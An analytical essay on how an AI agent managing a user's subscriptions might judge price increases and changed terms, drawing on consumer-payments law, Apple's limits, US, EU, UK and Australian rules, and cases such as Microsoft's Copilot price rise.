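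American payments law has a much lower threshold with a milder consequence. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, a consumer is entitled to written notice at least ten days before a recurring debit from their bank account if it will "vary in amount" from the previous debit or from the amount they preauthorized (12 CFR 1005.10(d)). Even a one-cent difference requires notice, but the change doesn't need the customer's approval. The seller or bank may let the customer choose to receive notice only of debits outside a specified range, or of changes larger than an agreed amount. The official commentary gives the example of a gas bill, with a range from the lowest summer bill to the highest winter one. The rule doesn't cover credit cards.

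Under the Reserve Bank of India's framework for recurring card payments, a customer who sets up a mandate also chooses either a fixed amount or a variable amount with a maximum. Changing the mandate requires the customer to authenticate again, such as with a one-time passcode. So does any single charge above an overall cap, which the Reserve Bank raised to 15,000 rupees for most purposes in June 2022. The storage plan would be far below that cap even at $16, so only the customer's chosen amount or maximum could make the increase require new authentication. If the customer chose a fixed amount, the $11 charge would require it too.

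### The storage plan under all of them

| Test | $10 to $11 | $10 to $16 | $10 with ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance to a reasonable consumer | Arguable: it concerns cost, but few may care | Material | Material, since the seller advertised "no ads" |
| Harm to use | Not covered | Not covered | Material if the effect on use is more than minor |
| Departure from expectation | Probably not material | Probably material, unless the seller announced it | Not material |
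| App Store limits | Notice only | Consent needed | Not covered |
| Regulation E | Notice, unless the customer chose a range | Notice, unless the customer chose a wide range | Not covered |
| Indian card mandates | Depends on the customer's own figure | Depends on the customer's own figure | Not covered |

The tests differ most on the ads, which are material under the importance test and possibly under the harm test, but not under any rule based only on the amount.

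The one-dollar rise to $11 triggers Regulation E but is well below the App Store limits. Regulation E only requires a letter, while under Apple's consent rule a customer who ignores the message loses the subscription. It makes sense to set a lower threshold for sending a letter than for cutting somebody off, so the different thresholds don't mean that American regulators and Apple disagree about how much a dollar matters. Apple itself sends notices about increases that are too small to need consent. An agent that borrows one of these thresholds should consider what it was for. On that view, $11 may be worth a line in a monthly summary even if it isn't a reason to stop the payment.

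The expectation test and the App Store limits give the same results in the table, partly because the price happens to be $10. A customer who has paid $2 a month for years would probably be surprised by a $6 charge, but the App Store limits would allow it.

Under agency law, the question is whether the agent can still reasonably believe that the user wants the payment made. For price, the expectation test seems the best fit, because it starts from what this payer has been paying. For other terms, importance works better than harm to use. If the seller began sharing billing details with other companies, the solicitor who keeps client files there could store and fetch them as before, with almost no harm to use, but would still want to leave. Numeric limits are a useful fallback, mainly because an agent can apply them without having to make a judgment, but figures such as 50% or $5 aren't derived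 from what any particular user wanted.

### The average consumer or this user?

Most of these tests use an imaginary person who is reasonable and fairly typical. The FTC's 1983 letter quotes an earlier decision on why this is fair to sellers. A company that speaks to millions can't be responsible for every odd reading of what it says. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, for example, but a bakery that sells it in America hasn't deceived anybody.

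An agent works for one person, which weakens that reason considerably. There is still a decent case for using the average consumer as the standard, because the agent often has little else to go on. Someone who installed it last week and typed one sentence about storage has told it almost nothing about how they feel about price, so the best available guess is what people generally want.

An average is also easier to check. A developer can test whether an agent stops at a 60% increase, and a user who complains can compare the agent's decision with a published standard. A claim that the agent judged the increase acceptable to this particular user is much harder to check. To work out how much a dollar matters to its user, an agent would also have to look through bank balances, wages and other bills, and some people would rather pay the dollar than allow that.

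But an average can be badly wrong for many people at once. Suppose sixty out of a hundred subscribers would accept $16 and forty would cancel. An agent that goes with the majority renews for everyone, and forty people keep paying for something they would have dropped. An agent that asks everyone bothers sixty people with a question they didn't need. The second mistake does much less harm, at least if the question arrives in good time. The FTC similarly considers a material practice deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers. That rule is about what people understand, not what they care about, but it reflects a similar concern for customers in the minority.

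The legal tests also allow for differences between people. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC takes the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. The letter also cites the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which deals with civil wrongs. Under the Restatement, a fact is material if a reasonable person would find it important, or if the speaker knows that this recipient would, because of "his or her own peculiarities". An agent with access to two years of a person's email is likely to know some of what matters to that person in particular.

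The European tests combine subjective and objective standards. Article 76 starts from the payer's own spending but adds the word "reasonably". Article 19 refers to "the consumer's" use of the service, but the directive's preamble calls for an objective assessment based on what is normal for services of that type, so Article 19 may not help someone who finds even a small banner unbearable.

If a user on a tight budget has $10.40 in the account on billing day, the $10 charge would clear but the $11 charge would fail, and the bank might add a fee much larger than the increase. The extra dollar plainly matters to this user, but the App Store limits would require only a notice. The expectation test isn't much better. A low balance might count among the "relevant circumstances", but the test concerns what the payer could have expected, and people can expect a charge they can't afford.

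The agent only has to decide whether to check with the user, not what the user can afford. It would be overstepping if it cancelled the plan because a bank balance made the user look poor, since the user could have money in another account. There is often better evidence than a balance. For example, the user may have said "I can't go over $10", or dropped a music service last year when it went up by a dollar.

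Users can sometimes enforce such a limit themselves. The Portugal Brief explains that under the new EU regulation, customers could set a maximum per transaction or per period for each payment method, and the bank couldn't change it on its own. But a card's limit applies to everything the customer buys with it, so a $10 ceiling for storage would only be practical on a card used for nothing else.

The opposite case is a user who says, "I don't care what it costs, just don't lose my files." The rise to $16 is material by almost any general standard, but it doesn't matter to this user, so the agent doesn't need to ask about it. If the user is traveling and doesn't answer, an agent that waits may let the plan lapse and lose the files. Even if the agent thinks the user is being careless with money, the decision is the user's. The FTC likewise doesn't ask whether consumers' preferences are objectively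 justified.

The remark is about price, so it doesn't settle whether the user would accept ads. Someone who is happy to pay extra may have bought the plan to avoid them. Read literally, the remark covers a genuine rise to $400 a month, but most people who talk like this probably have some range in mind. At $400, the agent would do well to check that the user meant it, as long as checking doesn't put the files at risk.

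On balance, the agent should go by the user's own view of what is material wherever it has evidence of that view, and otherwise by the average consumer's. A hint, such as the cancelled music service, is enough to make the agent stricter than average, because if it is wrong, the user usually loses only a few seconds answering a question. The agent should have something close to an explicit statement from the user before it is more relaxed than average, because if it is wrong, it spends the user's money. One objection is that people with the least money would get the most questions, but they could stop most of them with a single instruction, such as "anything up to $13 is fine".

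## Small changes that add up, and changes other than price

A user who says "anything up to $13 is fine" gives the agent a fixed point to measure changes from. Most users don't give one, so the agent has to choose it. Sellers usually raise a price a little every year or two, rarely by 150% at once, and each increase looks modest compared with the previous price. *Drift* is the total difference between the current terms and the baseline terms after several such changes.

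### Three prices to compare with

Suppose the user approved the storage plan at $10. A year later the seller raised the price to $12, and the agent paid it without telling the user. Now the seller announces that the price will be $14 from next month. The increase is $2 if the agent compares the new price with the last one it paid, but $4 if it compares it with the price the user approved.

| The agent compares $14 with | Earlier price | Increase |
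|---|---|---|
| The last payment | $12 | 17% |
| The last price the seller announced | $14 | None |
| The last price the user knowingly approved | $10 | 40% |

If a seller announces every increase, the middle figure is always zero, so that comparison catches little besides billing errors and sellers who forget to give notice.

Comparing with the last payment has a different fault, which is that the agent made that payment without asking the user. If paying $12 made $12 the new baseline, the agent could enlarge its own authority by using it, which agency law doesn't allow. The expectation test in European payments law has a similar weakness, because the payer's previous spending rises with every charge that goes through. An agent that uses the test should fix the expected amount at the price the user last approved.

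Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in November 2024 that banks must refund fees they had raised by treating silence as consent, even to customers who had paid for years without protest, according to PwC Deutschland's *Bundesgerichtshof entscheidet über die Erstattung von Bankgebühren* (2024). In energy contracts, however, the same court lets customers challenge an increase only if they object within three years of the bill. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice body, attributes the difference to taxes and levies, which leave energy companies with much less control over their prices than banks have over their fees.

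In April 2026, the Court of Rome found that Netflix had raised its Italian prices unlawfully in 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2024 (The Next Web, 2026). Netflix must return fees to their level before the increases and reimburse subscribers, according to Fortune (2026), though it plans to appeal. TheWrap's *Netflix Must Reimburse Subscribers in Italy After Years of Unlawful Price Increases* reports that a consumer group's lawyers put the four increases at €8 a month in total for the Premium plan, which cost €11.99 in 2015. Comparing each price only with the previous one would not show that total.

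Both courts dealt with invalid contract clauses, and a valid clause might have let the seller keep the money. But even a valid clause wouldn't show that the user had told an agent to pay the higher price.

### How far a price can climb in small steps

Suppose an agent accepts any increase of up to 10% over the last payment. A $10 plan can then cost $11 after one increase and 10 × 1.1ⁿ dollars after *n* increases, with no upper limit. The price can pass $20 at the eighth increase and $100 at the twenty-fifth, even though no single increase exceeds 10%. A stricter tolerance only slows the growth. At 2%, the price can still pass $20 at the thirty-sixth increase. A tolerance in dollars doesn't limit the total either, since *n* increases of $5 add 5*n* dollars to the price.

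Apple's limits for App Store subscriptions have this gap because they apply to increases over the "current price" (*Manage pricing for auto-renewable subscriptions*). Suppose a plan goes from $10 to $15, then $20, then $25, with slightly more than a year between increases. Each increase is $5, which is 50%, then 33%, then 25% of the current price. None exceeds Apple's limits or comes within 12 months of another. Unless local law requires consent, the subscriber gets three notices and ends up paying 150% more.

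The customer version, Apple's *About subscription price changes*, can be read more strictly, to mean that an increase needs consent unless it stays within both limits. Even on that reading, none of the three steps needs consent. The developer version allows even more, because a seller who raises the price by exactly 50% each time never exceeds the percentage limit. Three such increases raise a $10 price to $33.75.

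Apple also lets sellers keep existing subscribers on an old price while new customers pay more. If the seller keeps a user at $10 and later moves them to $25 in one step, the price rises by $15, or 150%, so Apple asks for consent. The starting and final prices are the same as in the earlier example, but this time the user has to agree.

Disney+'s ad-free plan in the United States has followed this pattern, according to figures in TechSpot's *Disney+ raises prices again as ad-free plan climbs* (2026).

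| Year | Monthly price | Increase over previous price | Increase since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.99 | | |
| 2021 | $7.99 | 14% | 14% |
| 2022 | $10.99 | 38% | 57% |
| 2023 | $13.99 | 27% | 100% |
| 2024 | $15.99 | 14% | 129% |
| 2025 | $18.99 | 19% | 172% |
| 2026 | $21.49 | 13% | 207% |

No step was above 50% or $5, yet the price more than tripled.

### A simple detector

An agent can catch this kind of drift with a little arithmetic and a list:

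1. Divide the current price by the baseline price. Fees count as part of the price, so $10 plus a $1.50 service fee is $11.50.
2. Flag the payment if the result is above a cumulative limit, such as 1.25, meaning 25% more than the user approved.
3. Keep a separate list of other terms, and flag any change to them whatever has happened to the price. For the storage plan, the list would include storage space, ads, contract length, cancellation, data use, dispute terms and the seller.

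A flag tells the agent to review whether its authority still covers the payment. Some reviews will end without a message to the user.

An inflation allowance raises the baseline price a little each year before the division. TechSpot puts average US inflation since 2019 at 3.84% a year, which turns a $10 baseline into $10.38 after one year, $10.78 after two and $11.20 after three. Here is the storage plan with three invented increases:

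| After | Price | Increase over last payment | Price ÷ baseline | The same, with inflation allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $11.00 | 10% | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2 years | $12.00 | 9% | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 3 years | $13.50 | 12.5% | 1.35 | 1.21 |

With a limit of 1.25, the detector flags the third increase if it ignores inflation and flags nothing if it allows for it.

Now suppose ads appear after eighteen months. The price is only $11, but ads are on the list, so the detector flags the change. If the agent tells the user about both the ads and the $11 price, and the user decides to carry on, the baseline becomes $11 with ads. The later charge of $13.50 is then 1.23 times the baseline and passes even without an inflation allowance. If the agent mentions only the ads, the user hasn't knowingly approved $11, so the price baseline stays at $10.

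The Disney+ prices give some idea of how often such a detector would interrupt users. For a user who joined at launch and accepted every increase they were asked about, a limit of 1.25 would flag three of the six increases, in 2022, 2023 and 2025. With the inflation allowance, and counting a full year between increases, it would flag two, in 2022 and 2024. The $21.49 price would then be six cents below the limit.

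There is a fair case for an inflation allowance. Backblaze's *Subscription Updates for Computer Backup* (2019) announced a rise to $6 a month from the $5 charged since 2008. American consumer prices had gone up by about a fifth in that time, so the backup service cost about the same in real terms. In a country with high inflation, an agent without an allowance would flag almost everything. In Turkey, DonanımHaber's *Google One aboneliklerine yüzde 70 civarında zam geliyor* reports increases in Google's storage plan of about 50% in 2023, 400% in early 2025 and 70% in 2026. Together they multiply the starting price by nearly thirteen. General inflation explains some of that rise but far from all of it, so a detector with an allowance would still have flagged it.

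But the user approved an amount in dollars, and their income may not have kept up with prices. The allowance also keeps raising the limit until someone reviews it. After ten years at 3.84%, a $10 plan could cost $18.22 without the agent flagging it. Since the allowance would have saved the Disney+ subscriber only one question in seven years, it seems better to leave it off where inflation is low, unless the user asks for it.

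### Cases the price ratio gets wrong

If the seller disclosed when an introductory price would end, the original authorization already covers the increase, as it does when a free trial ends. Suppose the sales page offered the plan at $5 for three months and $10 after that. An agent that stored only the $5 price would mistake the increase to $10 for a change in terms, so it has to store the schedule of prices by date. If the fourth bill is $12, the agent compares it with $10. Apple similarly protects people on introductory offers when the seller raises the price, by letting them renew at least once more at the price they saw when they subscribed.

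In South Korea, where the rules are stricter, Apple collects consent when a trial or offer converts to the regular price. That makes sense for people who never noticed the later price. If the agent told its user about "the $5 deal" but didn't mention that the price would later be $10, the user hasn't approved $10 either.

The authorization also covers a price cut, which Apple applies to existing subscriptions automatically. The agent should leave the baseline unchanged after a cut. If the plan falls to $8 and later returns to $10, the user has already agreed to $10 and hasn't withdrawn that agreement. If the agent had lowered the baseline to $8, it would treat the return to $10 as a 25% increase.

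*Less product for the same price* is harder to judge, because the answer depends on what the user needs. In October 2026, Microsoft replaced the six separate one-terabyte storage allowances in its 365 Family and Premium plans with a shared pool of two terabytes, at the same price (Office Watch, *Microsoft 365 OneDrive Storage Cut*, 2026). Premium costs $200 a year, so a household that filled all six terabytes goes from paying $33 per terabyte to paying $100. People who never shared the plan had one terabyte and now have two (Oberoi, *Microsoft 365 is making a big cut to your OneDrive storage perk*, 2026), so their price per terabyte halves.

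Office Watch gives the example of four relatives who each store 700 GB of photographs and would be 800 GB over the new limit. Their agent probably no longer has authority to renew, while the agent of someone who lives alone probably does. The price is the same in both cases, so the agent has to check how much the household stores. It has time, because existing customers keep the old storage until their first renewal on or after May 2, 2027. Until then it should not change the plan, since moving from Family to Premium brings the storage cut forward.

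A provider can also raise the price and cut the quantity over time. Microsoft had already raised the subscription's price in early 2025, according to *5 OneDrive Alternatives Worth Switching To* (Smith, 2026). A 20% price increase and a 20% cut in storage might each look tolerable, but together they raise the price per gigabyte by 50%. For storage, the agent should therefore track the price per gigabyte as well as the bill.

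A service can be reduced without a change in price. *Backblaze silently redefines 'unlimited' backups* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Backblaze's backup program stopped copying folders that sync to Dropbox, OneDrive and similar services, and that the company disclosed this only in the software's release notes. One developer learned that Backblaze had also excluded his Git folders, which hold code and its history, when he tried to recover them. An agent watching only the bill and the inbox would have missed the change too. By the standard for human agents, an agent with no way of knowing about a change keeps its authority, but the user can still lose files, which is a good reason for the agent to read release notes.

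*An added feature with a higher price* is a price increase for anyone who didn't want the feature. Backblaze (2023) raised its monthly plan from $7 to $9 and stopped charging $2 for a year of old file versions. Monthly customers who already had the feature paid the same total as before. Everyone else paid 29% more for an option they had to switch on themselves. If the agent subtracted the feature's list price from the increase, a seller could hide any increase by adding something the user never asked for. Backblaze had written in *Subscription Changes for Computer Backup* (2021) that it had "no plans to raise prices in the future", so an agent shouldn't give much weight to such reassurances.

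Fortune (2022) reported that Disney's basic plan, which cost $7.99 without ads, would carry ads from December 2022, and that staying ad-free would cost $10.99. Staying at $7.99 keeps the price ratio at 1.00 but loses the ad-free term, which is on the list, while keeping that term raises the ratio to 1.38. The authorization for an ad-free plan at $7.99 covers neither option, and the agent has no basis for choosing one for the user.

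Permission to renew a subscription month by month doesn't include permission to switch to a longer commitment, even at a lower monthly price. In 2023, Backblaze charged $9 a month for its monthly plan and $189 for its two-year plan, or $7.88 a month. A monthly customer can leave having paid for only one more month, whereas a two-year customer pays the full $189 at the start. Twenty-one monthly payments also come to $189, so the two-year plan saves money only for customers who stay longer than 21 months.

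If a service changes owner but the service and its terms stay the same, the authorization usually still holds. However, a familiar amount going to an unfamiliar payee could be fraud, so the agent should confirm that the new company took over the plan. It should also find out what happens to the user's files. The solicitor who stores client documents may have chosen the old company for its privacy policy. If so, the authority doesn't extend to a buyer with a looser one.

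### Is the limit arbitrary?

Any cumulative limit is somewhat arbitrary. A user's wishes don't suddenly change between 24% and 26%, and no study shows that 25% is the right figure. A seller who knew that most agents used a 25% limit could stop at 24%.

Even without a stated limit, an agent pays at some prices and stops at others, but the user can't see where it stops. The user can adjust an explicit limit in advance and later check the agent's log for the baseline, its date, the current price and the calculation. A seller who raises the price 24% to stay under the limit gains at most $2.40 a month on a $10 plan until the user approves a new baseline. If the agent compared prices only with the last payment, the seller could add another 24% every year.

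This reply is less convincing for people who never open the settings. The developer chooses the number for them, and an audit would show that the agent followed it, not that it suited them. A percentage also works badly for very cheap and very expensive plans, since 25% is 50 cents on a $2 plan and $50 on a $200 one. A dollar limit for each plan avoids that, and the agent can propose one when the user first gives the instruction: "I'll keep this renewed and check with you if it goes above $12.50." The user can then correct the limit before the agent pays anything.

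## Whether notice and silence count as agreement to new terms

An agent that finds a price of $16 where the user approved $10 may conclude that the user never agreed to the increase. But the seller can often reply that it emailed the user about the increase a month ago, and that the user agreed by not canceling. If the seller is right, an agent that stops to ask is asking about an increase the user has already accepted.

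### The argument from silence

Negative options depend on an argument that sellers rarely spell out. For a change in terms, it goes like this:

1. The seller told the customer about the new terms before they took effect.
2. The customer could refuse them at little cost.
3. A customer who opposed the new terms would therefore have refused.
4. This customer did nothing.
5. So this customer agrees to the new terms.

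This is a decent argument when its premises hold. Someone who gets a clear email about a two-dollar increase, could leave with one click and stays for another year probably doesn't mind much. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, has also said that subscriptions that renew by silence can lower transaction costs and keep a service running without interruption, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule*. Few users would want their backups to stop whenever a seller reworded its terms.

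Still, silence doesn't normally count as accepting an offer. Section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts allows a few exceptions. Silence can count if the customer takes a service knowing that the seller expects payment and having had a chance to turn it down, if the customer means the silence as acceptance, or if past dealings make it reasonable to expect the customer to object. A seller can use any of these exceptions more easily against a customer who knew about the change, so the first premise matters a great deal.

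The first two premises are partly legal questions. The third is a claim about how people behave, so field studies can test it better than court cases can.

### Terms the customer never saw

In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *Douglas v. Talk America*, the leading American case on unannounced changes. Joe Douglas had bought long-distance phone service from AOL, and Talk America took over the business. Talk America added service charges, an arbitration clause, a class action waiver and a clause applying New York law, and posted the new contract on its website. According to Douglas, the company never told him about the changes, and he kept using the service for four years.

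The court refused to hold Douglas to the new terms. One side can't change a contract without the other's consent, and even if continued use can show consent, it can do so only after proper notice. Talk America charged his card automatically, so he had no reason to visit the website, as is usual for someone with a standing payment.

The court reasoned in part that checking for changes would have been a lot of work, since Douglas would have had to visit the site every day and compare the posted contract, word by word, with his old one. An AI agent can do that easily, so a seller might one day argue that a customer with an agent has no excuse for missing a posted change. I don't expect that argument to succeed, because the court relied mainly on the lack of consent, and being able to check for new terms more easily doesn't mean a customer has agreed to them.

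In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), the bank notified customers, through a leaflet sent with their statements, that disputes would now go to arbitration or a similar procedure. It relied on a clause that let it change the terms of an account after giving notice. A California appeals court held that the clause covered only the kinds of terms the original contract dealt with, which didn't include how to resolve disputes.

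On that reasoning, a change clause in the storage contract would probably let the seller raise the price, since the contract has always had one, but not add a new kind of term such as an arbitration clause. The result varies by state. A Delaware statute, for instance, lets banks add arbitration clauses to credit card agreements by giving notice.

Most sellers now announce changes by email. In 2016, in litigation over Facebook's face-recognition feature, a federal judge in California found that users had agreed to new terms by continuing to use Facebook after it emailed them about the terms and showed them an alert on the site. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), Amazon wanted to hold a delivery driver to terms it had updated in 2019, but it couldn't produce the email it relied on or show that the driver had received it, so the Ninth Circuit applied the 2016 terms.

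These decisions depend on what the seller can prove about the message and what the customer did next. An agent can affect both, since it opens the mail and may log in to the account every month.

The FTC objects to changes that sellers make quietly or apply retroactively. In February 2024, its staff warned AI companies and others that it could be unfair or deceptive to loosen their data practices and tell customers only through a quiet, retroactive edit to the terms. The FTC's best-known case on price involved the pest-control company Orkin, which had promised customers a fixed annual fee for renewing their termite guarantees. In 1980, Orkin wrote to about 207,000 of them to say that the fee would rise by $25 or 40%, whichever was greater. The Commission found this unfair in 1986, and an appeals court agreed two years later. The customers had notice and could have left, but they would have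 lost the fixed fee they had bargained for. The case helps only users whose seller promised a price, which the storage company didn't.

### Federal law on renewals

No general federal rule specifies how an American seller must announce a price increase to a subscriber. Regulation E's ten-day notice requirement doesn't apply to subscriptions charged to a credit card.

The FTC's Negative Option Rule dates from 1973 and applies only to prenotification plans for goods, such as book clubs. Sellers must disclose seven terms before a customer joins and give members at least ten days to reject each item. This makes a fairly strong case for treating silence as agreement, because the seller announces every purchase and leaves time to refuse it. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that the rule covered only 25 sellers.

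The main federal law on online subscriptions is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, or ROSCA. A seller that uses a negative option online has three duties:

- to disclose all material terms clearly before taking the customer's billing information
- to get the customer's express informed consent before charging the account
- to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges

The first duty applies at sign-up. The second might apply to a later price increase, since a customer who gave informed consent to $10 hasn't obviously consented to $16. A seller would answer that the customer consented to a plan whose price could change, and none of the three duties explicitly covers later changes. The third duty supports the premise that refusing is easy, but only for customers who know there is something to refuse.

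In October 2024, the FTC extended its rule to nearly all negative options. The Eighth Circuit vacated the new version on July 8, 2025, shortly before sellers had to comply with all of it, because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis. The FTC didn't appeal, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. A notice from the FTC (2026), effective February 12, restored the official text to its form before November 2024, as Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026) confirms.

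The loss of the 2024 rule has a limited effect on changed terms. Its four core requirements were a ban on misrepresentations, disclosure of material terms, informed consent and simple cancellation. They would have made it easier to leave after a price increase, but they mainly covered how people join and quit.

The FTC started again in March 2026 with a request for comments, and the comment period closed on April 13. It reported that complaints had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule* (2026) considers a new rule likely, but Kelley Drye notes that the request doesn't guarantee one and that the last attempt took about five years. Meanwhile, the FTC can still bring cases under ROSCA and under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. Several courts have held that billing people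 without their express informed consent is unfair.

### Deadlines in California, delay in Britain

Most states have their own laws on automatic renewal. California's is among the more detailed, and amendments that took effect on July 1, 2025 added a specific duty on fee changes. The main notices to existing customers are these:

| Event | When the seller must give notice |
|---|---|
| A material change in terms | Before the change takes effect |
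| A change in the fee | 7 to 30 days before it takes effect |
| Renewal of a plan with an initial term of a year or more | 15 to 45 days before the renewal |
| The end of a free trial or discount lasting more than 31 days | 3 to 21 days before it ends |
| No change at all | Once a year, as a reminder |

If the storage plan goes up to $16 on June 1, the seller has to tell customers in California between May 2 and May 25. The notice must explain how to cancel, and customers must be able to keep a copy. An earlier announcement isn't enough on its own, presumably because people forget. The law sets no number of days for notice about ads or new data-sharing terms, so the seller could comply with a much shorter warning.

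The notice window also affects how often an agent needs to check the mail. An agent that reviews subscriptions on the first of each month might not see a notice that arrived on May 25 until the day of the charge.

California requires sellers to notify customers of a fee change but doesn't require a new agreement. A customer who says nothing for the rest of May will pay $16 in June, and the seller will have met its duty under this part of the law. The statute makes the argument's first premise more likely to be true but doesn't affect the rest.

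Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further, providing for regular reminder notices, easier exits and a cooling-off period after some renewals. But those rules won't come into force until spring 2027, according to TLT's *CMA launches consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*. Until then, regulators have to use general consumer law.

Other lawmakers have focused on cancellation. Since October 1, 2026, New York City has required that cancelling a subscription be as easy as signing up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). Such rules reduce the number of clicks, but clicking is only part of the work of refusing new terms. A storage customer who cancels in ten seconds may still have to spend a weekend moving 700 GB of photographs.

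Under the basic rule in the American Law Institute's Restatement of Consumer Contracts, silence counts as accepting a new standard term only if the customer had reasonable notice and a reasonable chance to reject the term and stay on the old one. A contract may instead offer the customer a chance to leave, provided that leaving doesn't involve unreasonable cost, loss of value or personal burden. Courts don't have to follow the Restatement, but it offers a sensible test of whether a customer could easily refuse.

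### Microsoft's missing third option

Cases against Microsoft show how a seller can send every notice on time and still leave both premises in doubt. On October 31, 2024, Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the home versions of Microsoft 365 in Australia and announced higher prices. The annual Personal plan rose about 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan rose from A$139 to A$179.

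Microsoft sent two emails to about 2.7 million people who had automatic renewal switched on, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft faces court over alleged Copilot deception of 2.7 million*. The first went out at least 30 days before renewal, with the subject "Upcoming price change for your Microsoft 365 subscription". In the second, sent seven days before renewal, Microsoft gave the new price and told customers they would pay it unless they cancelled at least two days before the renewal date, which left them about five days to act.

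Customers could also move to a "Classic" plan, which kept their existing features without Copilot at the old price, but neither email mentioned it. According to *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, a press release from the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, subscribers were offered the Classic plan only after they selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. The ACCC sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had deliberately hidden the plan to keep more people on the more expensive one. The regulator had learned of the Classic plan partly from customers' reports and Reddit discussions.

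Ten days later, Microsoft (2025) apologized, writing "We fell short of our standards here," and offered to refund the difference to subscribers who switched to Classic by December 31, 2025. People who did nothing stayed on the higher price and got no refund, so the remedy was also a negative option. The Australian law firm Maddocks (2025) noted that the offer was not a settlement, and the regulator continued to seek penalties.

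Microsoft has since filed a defence, which Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) sets out. The company accepts that the emails and the October blog post didn't mention Classic. It argues that:

- new features are the essence of a software subscription, so Copilot was part of what customers had signed up for
- Classic was a "retention offer", a limited product for people who were already leaving, and belonged in the cancellation process
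- the emails invited customers to manage their subscriptions, and a blog post and support article in January 2025 did mention the Classic plan

The first argument is the most interesting for standing authority. Subscribers do expect software to change, and an agent that asked about every new feature would be useless, but that doesn't mean subscribers expect to pay 45% more for new features. The argument also doesn't explain why customers had to start cancelling to learn that they could avoid the increase. The January post came too late for anyone whose plan renewed in December. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message makes on an ordinary reader. As of July 20, 2026, the court had not ruled.

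In the UK, customers got Copilot at no extra charge until their subscription period ended, and Microsoft then moved them to a more expensive plan unless they cancelled or chose another. The annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it, according to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on July 27, 2026. According to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA has made no finding and promises an update by the end of the year. Italy's competition authority had opened a similar inquiry a month earlier, according to Clubic's *Microsoft sous enquête en Italie* (2026).

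If the ACCC is right about the facts, customers knew the new price and the date, but didn't know they could refuse and keep Word at their old price, which mattered most to their decision. The only alternative they could see was to lose the software altogether. Their silence shows at most that they preferred paying more to having no Microsoft 365. It is poor evidence that they preferred Copilot at A$159 to the old plan at A$109.

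An agent that relied on the emails would have given its user the same false choice. If it had borrowed Apple's 50% limit as its threshold, it would also have missed the 45% increase.

In a new inquiry, the FTC asks whether sellers should be able to make "save" offers, which are discounts for customers who are trying to cancel. A strict limit would spare customers some nagging, but it might also remove the one page where a seller reveals its cheaper plan, unless the seller had to disclose that plan in the renewal notice.

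### When the agent reads the notice

So far, the customer has been the one reading the email. If an AI agent reads it and the user doesn't, the seller may argue that the user knows about the new price anyway.

For human agents, that argument often succeeds. Section 5.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency covers notifications, which are messages sent to affect legal rights, such as a notice of a price increase. A notification to an agent counts as a notification to the principal if the agent has actual or apparent authority to receive it. Under section 5.03, if an agent knows or has reason to know a fact that is material to the agent's duties, the law generally treats the principal as having notice of it too.

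Notice to an agent can count as notice to the client even if the agent never passes it on. Suppose a bookkeeper reads a letter announcing the $16 price, files it and forgets about it. The seller can still treat the client as having notice, because the client chose the bookkeeper and could have arranged for regular reports, while the seller could do little more than write. The client may have a claim against the bookkeeper, who had a duty to pass on information the client would want, but that doesn't affect the seller.

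An exception applies when an agent acts against the principal, intending to serve only its own interests or someone else's. It might cover a provider that hid price increases from users to protect the commission the seller pays it, but it doesn't cover ordinary forgetfulness.

These rules don't apply directly to software, which isn't a legal agent, but a court could reach a similar result. Under § 15 of UETA, the model law on electronic transactions, an email can count as received once it enters a system the recipient uses for such messages, even if no individual knows it is there. Receipt doesn't by itself establish agreement, and other law determines the message's legal effect.

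One objection is that a program doesn't know things in the way a bookkeeper does. Nobody thinks a user knows everything their spam filter has scanned, for example. The objection seems right for spam filters but is less convincing for an agent that reads bills and decides which to pay, because the user has given it the task the notice was meant to inform.

The test in § 5.03 is similar, since it depends on whether the fact is material to the agent's duties. A new storage price would be material to the duties of an agent that manages subscriptions but not to those of one that only arranges meetings, even if both can open the same inbox. Almost every message is relevant to the duties of an agent told to "deal with my email". A seller could therefore claim that the user knew more when the agent's job is broader.

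Section 5.02 is usually less important here, because the seller writes to the user's own address and doesn't know that an agent reads the mail. It would matter more if the user gave the seller the agent's address as the billing contact, because that would in effect tell the seller to send notices there.

### An unread email and a filed one

Suppose the storage company emails the user on March 1 to announce that the price will be $16 from April 1. In one case, the user is busy and leaves the email unopened. In the other, an agent opens it, labels it "Billing" and moves it out of the inbox without telling the user.

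| | The email stays unread | The agent files it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The email has probably arrived in the legal sense. | The same. |
| Knowledge | The user can credibly deny having known the price. | The seller can argue that the agent's knowledge counts as the user's. |
| Chance of finding out | The email is still in the inbox, marked as new. | The email is in a folder the user may never open. |
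| The April payment | The seller relies on silence after a notice. | The seller relies on silence after somebody read the notice. |

The user in the second case is worse off in two ways, one of them practical. If the email sits unread in the inbox, the user might notice the subject line at some point in the thirty days, and filing the email removes most of that chance.

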